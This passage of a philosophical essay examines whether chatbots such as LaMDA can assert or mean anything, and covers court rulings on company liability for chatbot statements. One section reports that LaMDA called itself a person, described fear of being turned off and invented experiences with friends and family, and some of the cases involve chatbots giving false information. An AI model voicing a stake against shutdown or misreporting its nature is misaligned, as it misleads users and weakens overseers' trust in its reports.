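In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues that present-day language models cannot assert because they cannot respect the people they talk to. Almotahari uses "respect" to mean being disposed to take the other person's goal properly into account when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. If a tourist asks the way to the station, a respectful local tries to give directions that will get the tourist there.

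The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Cooperative speakers have this kind of respect for each other.
2. Someone who benefits from such respect in a shared activity owes it in return, and otherwise takes unfair advantage.
3. Nobody owes it to a language model.
4. Language models therefore do not have it, and are not cooperative speakers.
5. Asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do when they give their word, which depends on cooperation.
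6. Language models therefore cannot assert.

People can still learn from a model's statements, perhaps as they learn the time from a reliable clock.

The weak step is inferring what a model has from what people owe it. LaMDA's replies changed according to what the user seemed to want, which looks like at least part of respect in Almotahari's sense. Someone could conclude on that basis that users owe chatbots a little consideration. If that seems absurd, it is probably because nothing is good or bad for LaMDA, which is Butlin and Viebahn's argument again.

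People also assert things uncooperatively. A hostile witness, for example, may not want to help the lawyer and still lie under oath. Almotahari allows for this by defining assertion through its ideal cases, and admits that the definition is partly a choice of terminology. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument and still say LaMDA asserts things in a looser sense.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there is a more basic problem, which is that a model's outputs have no meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." They think her statement is false because she meant the animal. They extend the point to all words. "There is something in the boot" concerns a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, and the speaker's intention determines which language the sentence belongs to. If a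 model has no intentions, then on their view nothing determines what its words mean.

Stone and Stojnić reply that meaning is "a low bar". They argue that when Claude answers that Madrid is the capital of Spain, the sentence has its ordinary English meaning and is true, even if Claude has no mind and means nothing by it. They base this on the social conventions and mechanical processes behind human language. People also sometimes produce words that differ from what they had in mind.

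They also point out that critics of chatbots rely on the outputs having meaning. Guinzburg could accuse ChatGPT of inventing quotations only because its sentences attributed those lines to her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that outputs seem meaningful and can lead readers to true beliefs without having any meaning themselves. This reply is consistent, but it implies that a chatbot's false answer is as meaningless as a random string of letters, and that the two differ only in how readers interpret them.

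The bat example shows that intentions can settle what an ambiguous word means, but not that only intentions can. The rest of the conversation often seems enough, as with "he" in the reply about Nadal. Stone and Stojnić therefore have the better argument about LaMDA's ordinary factual replies. But they argue only that the sentences have meaning, and leave aside whether a chatbot means anything by them.

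### Three replies from LaMDA

Some of LaMDA's replies make the differences between these views easier to see. In one, LaMDA mentioned Rosalie Gascoigne's earlier flower arranging and gave the URL of a gallery's page. In another, it played Mount Everest, gave Edmund Hillary's age "when he first reached the top of me" and linked to Wikipedia.

The third comes from *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, an edited interview that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published in June 2022. Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient. LaMDA's reply affirmed this and described the model as "in fact, a person". Other replies described feeling happy or sad at times and being afraid of being turned off. Google said that its reviewers had found no support for Lemoine's claims, and dismissed him in July.

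None of the philosophers discusses all three replies, so most entries in the table are inferences from their views.

| View | Gascoigne's flower arranging | Hillary's age, as Everest | "In fact, a person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertion needs sanctions | Not an assertion, but possibly a description | Not an assertion, but possibly a description of Hillary | Not an assertion, and the groundedness training gives no reason to call it a description |
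| The company asserts by proxy | Google's assertion, if Google endorses LaMDA's factual replies | Google's assertion about Hillary, but not about being a mountain | Not Google's assertion, since Google rejected the claim |
| Proto-assertion | A good candidate | Partly a proto-assertion and partly pretence | A doubtful candidate |
| Make-believe | A character's remark from which users can learn | A remark by a character who is playing another character | A character's remark that Lemoine took literally |
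| Assertion needs respect | Not an assertion, but possibly a source of knowledge | The same | Not an assertion, and a poor source of knowledge |
| Outputs have no meaning | Meaningless | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| Outputs have meaning without a mind | Meaningful and true, if the gallery's page is right | Meaningful, though the speaker is fictional | Meaningful, and false if LaMDA was not a person |

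The proxy account fits the Everest reply well. A museum that hires an actor to play Queen Victoria vouches for the date the actor gives for her coronation, but not for the actor's claim to have been there. The account fits Lemoine's interview less well. A company can hardly assert by proxy that LaMDA was a person when it publicly denies this, so if anyone asserted it, Lemoine did.

Google's training for groundedness probably did not cover LaMDA's remarks about its feelings, even if Lemoine used a version that had received that training. Crowdworkers did not have to research claims about a persona, and a chatbot's account of its own feelings looks just like such a claim. They also could not have checked that account with a search tool. LaMDA listed spending time with friends and family as something it enjoyed, and when Lemoine pointed out that it described experiences it could not have had,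 it replied that it was trying to empathise.

Nothing in this part of the training, then, would have made LaMDA's remarks about feelings more likely to be true. A rule against such remarks would not make a model more accurate about its feelings either. Sparrow's rules forbade it to claim feelings, and it lost reward for doing so whether or not the claim was true, so its silence about feelings is no better as evidence than LaMDA's enthusiastic remarks.

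Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, draws the line between checked and unchecked statements differently. Its honesty standards apply to sincere assertions, in which Claude puts something forward as true in its own voice, but not to performative ones, which both sides understand are not direct expressions of Claude's views. Examples of performative assertions are lines in a play or a persuasive essay that a user has asked for.

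Google's exemption for persona claims depended on what a statement was about, while Anthropic's depends on what both sides understand the speaker to be doing. This makes little difference for the Everest reply, because a user who knows that mountains can't talk may still want Hillary's real age, and both companies would want that age to be right. The difference is clearest in Lemoine's interview, where he was not asking LaMDA to play a part. Under Anthropic's standard, LaMDA's answer would count as sincere and would have to be honest, but under Google's it could pass as a persona's remark that needed no source.

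Calling a statement sincere does not make it an assertion in Butlin and Viebahn's sense, since a company can require honesty of a system that cannot be sanctioned. It doesn't make the statement reliable either. Anthropic says in its constitution that it does not treat Claude's reports about its own consciousness as evidence, because training shapes those reports too.

### Who pays when a statement is false?

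Courts have mostly had to decide whether a company is liable for its chatbot's statements, not whether the chatbot can assert anything. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled in February 2024 on advice the airline's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died. The chatbot wrote that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page on the airline's website that stated customers could not claim the reduction after travelling.

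Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's statements. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which it called "a remarkable submission". It also did not accept that Moffatt should have checked the linked page, because the airline could not explain why customers should double-check one part of its website against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had negligently misinformed Moffatt and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

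The link in that answer worked and led to the right page, but the page contradicted the answer. LaMDA's measure of citation accuracy would still have counted the answer as a success. The ruling also raises a difficulty for Löhr, because the tribunal held a company answerable for one statement to one customer. But Air Canada's chatbot was not a companion that its owner had agreed to train.

OpenAI won a defamation case brought by the radio host Mark Walters in Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzlement. The court found that in the circumstances a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact. ChatGPT had warned Riehl about its limits, and Riehl had access to the real complaint and soon established that the claim was false. His access to the source helped OpenAI, because he was the only person who read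 the claim and he had checked it. The court also found that Walters had not shown negligence by OpenAI or any harm.

The ruling most relevant to grounding came from a regional court in Munich on 28 May 2026. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), two publishing companies complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. In January, searches for one of their names together with the German word for "scam" had produced summaries that accused them of luring customers into subscriptions and changing names to avoid detection. The summaries cited a law firm's warning. The publishers said the information concerned other companies, with which they had no connection.

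Google replied that these were not its "assertions" and that it was only displaying other people's information. It also pointed to customers' complaints about the publishers on review sites. The court mostly sided with the publishers, granting eight of the ten bans that one of them had requested. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German courts usually hold a search engine liable for the pages it lists only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because an overview combines pages into a new text, and this one contained claims that appeared nowhere in the cited pages.

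The court did not accept the argument that users could check the links. According to Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, it considered the overview "a self-contained statement with independently comprehensible content", with nothing to warn readers that it might be unreliable. Its view of control also differed from Löhr's. In a translation quoted by PC Gamer, the court reasoned that Google "alone has influence" over the system and its algorithms. On this view, Google could be responsible for a particular sentence without having foreseen it.

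A court in Berlin reached a different conclusion four days later, in a trademark and unfair competition case. According to the law firm Grünecker's commentary *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), the court thought users understand AI summaries as summaries of other people's websites, and declined to treat them as the search company's own commercial statements.

The two courts applied different laws, but they also read the summaries differently. The Munich court treated the summary in its case as a statement about the publishers, while the Berlin court read the one in its case as something closer to "according to these websites". Even under the Berlin reading, the Munich summary would have been inaccurate, because if the cited pages did not contain the accusations, a report that they did was also false.

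Grünecker adds that the Munich court may expect a company that receives a complaint to check whether its sources support the disputed text. That would make something like the "according to" test a legal duty, but only after a complaint. Google said it would appeal. Vetrugno lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that also moved towards holding companies liable, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may hear an appeal in the Hamm case. In the United States, Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google tried and failed to get the activist Robby Starbuck's defamation suit dismissed in July 2026. That decision lets the case go ahead but does not establish that Google is liable.

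These cases also bear on Butlin and Viebahn's conditions. Under the Munich order, Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each violation, so a false statement can be bad for Google in a way that it cannot be for the model. The summaries also changed after the publishers complained, a change Google attributed to machine learning. A company and its model together therefore come closer than the model alone to being a speaker that people can sanction. This makes the proxy account more attractive, at least where a company presents a system's answers as information.

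But people can sue over only a few false statements, because somebody has to have lost money or reputation. If LaMDA had given the wrong year for Gascoigne's first exhibition, nobody would have had a case. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024) argues that many such small errors, stated plausibly and confidently, could gradually degrade shared knowledge. It calls them "careless speech" and proposes a legal duty for companies to make their models' output more truthful, whether or not a particular person has been harmed.
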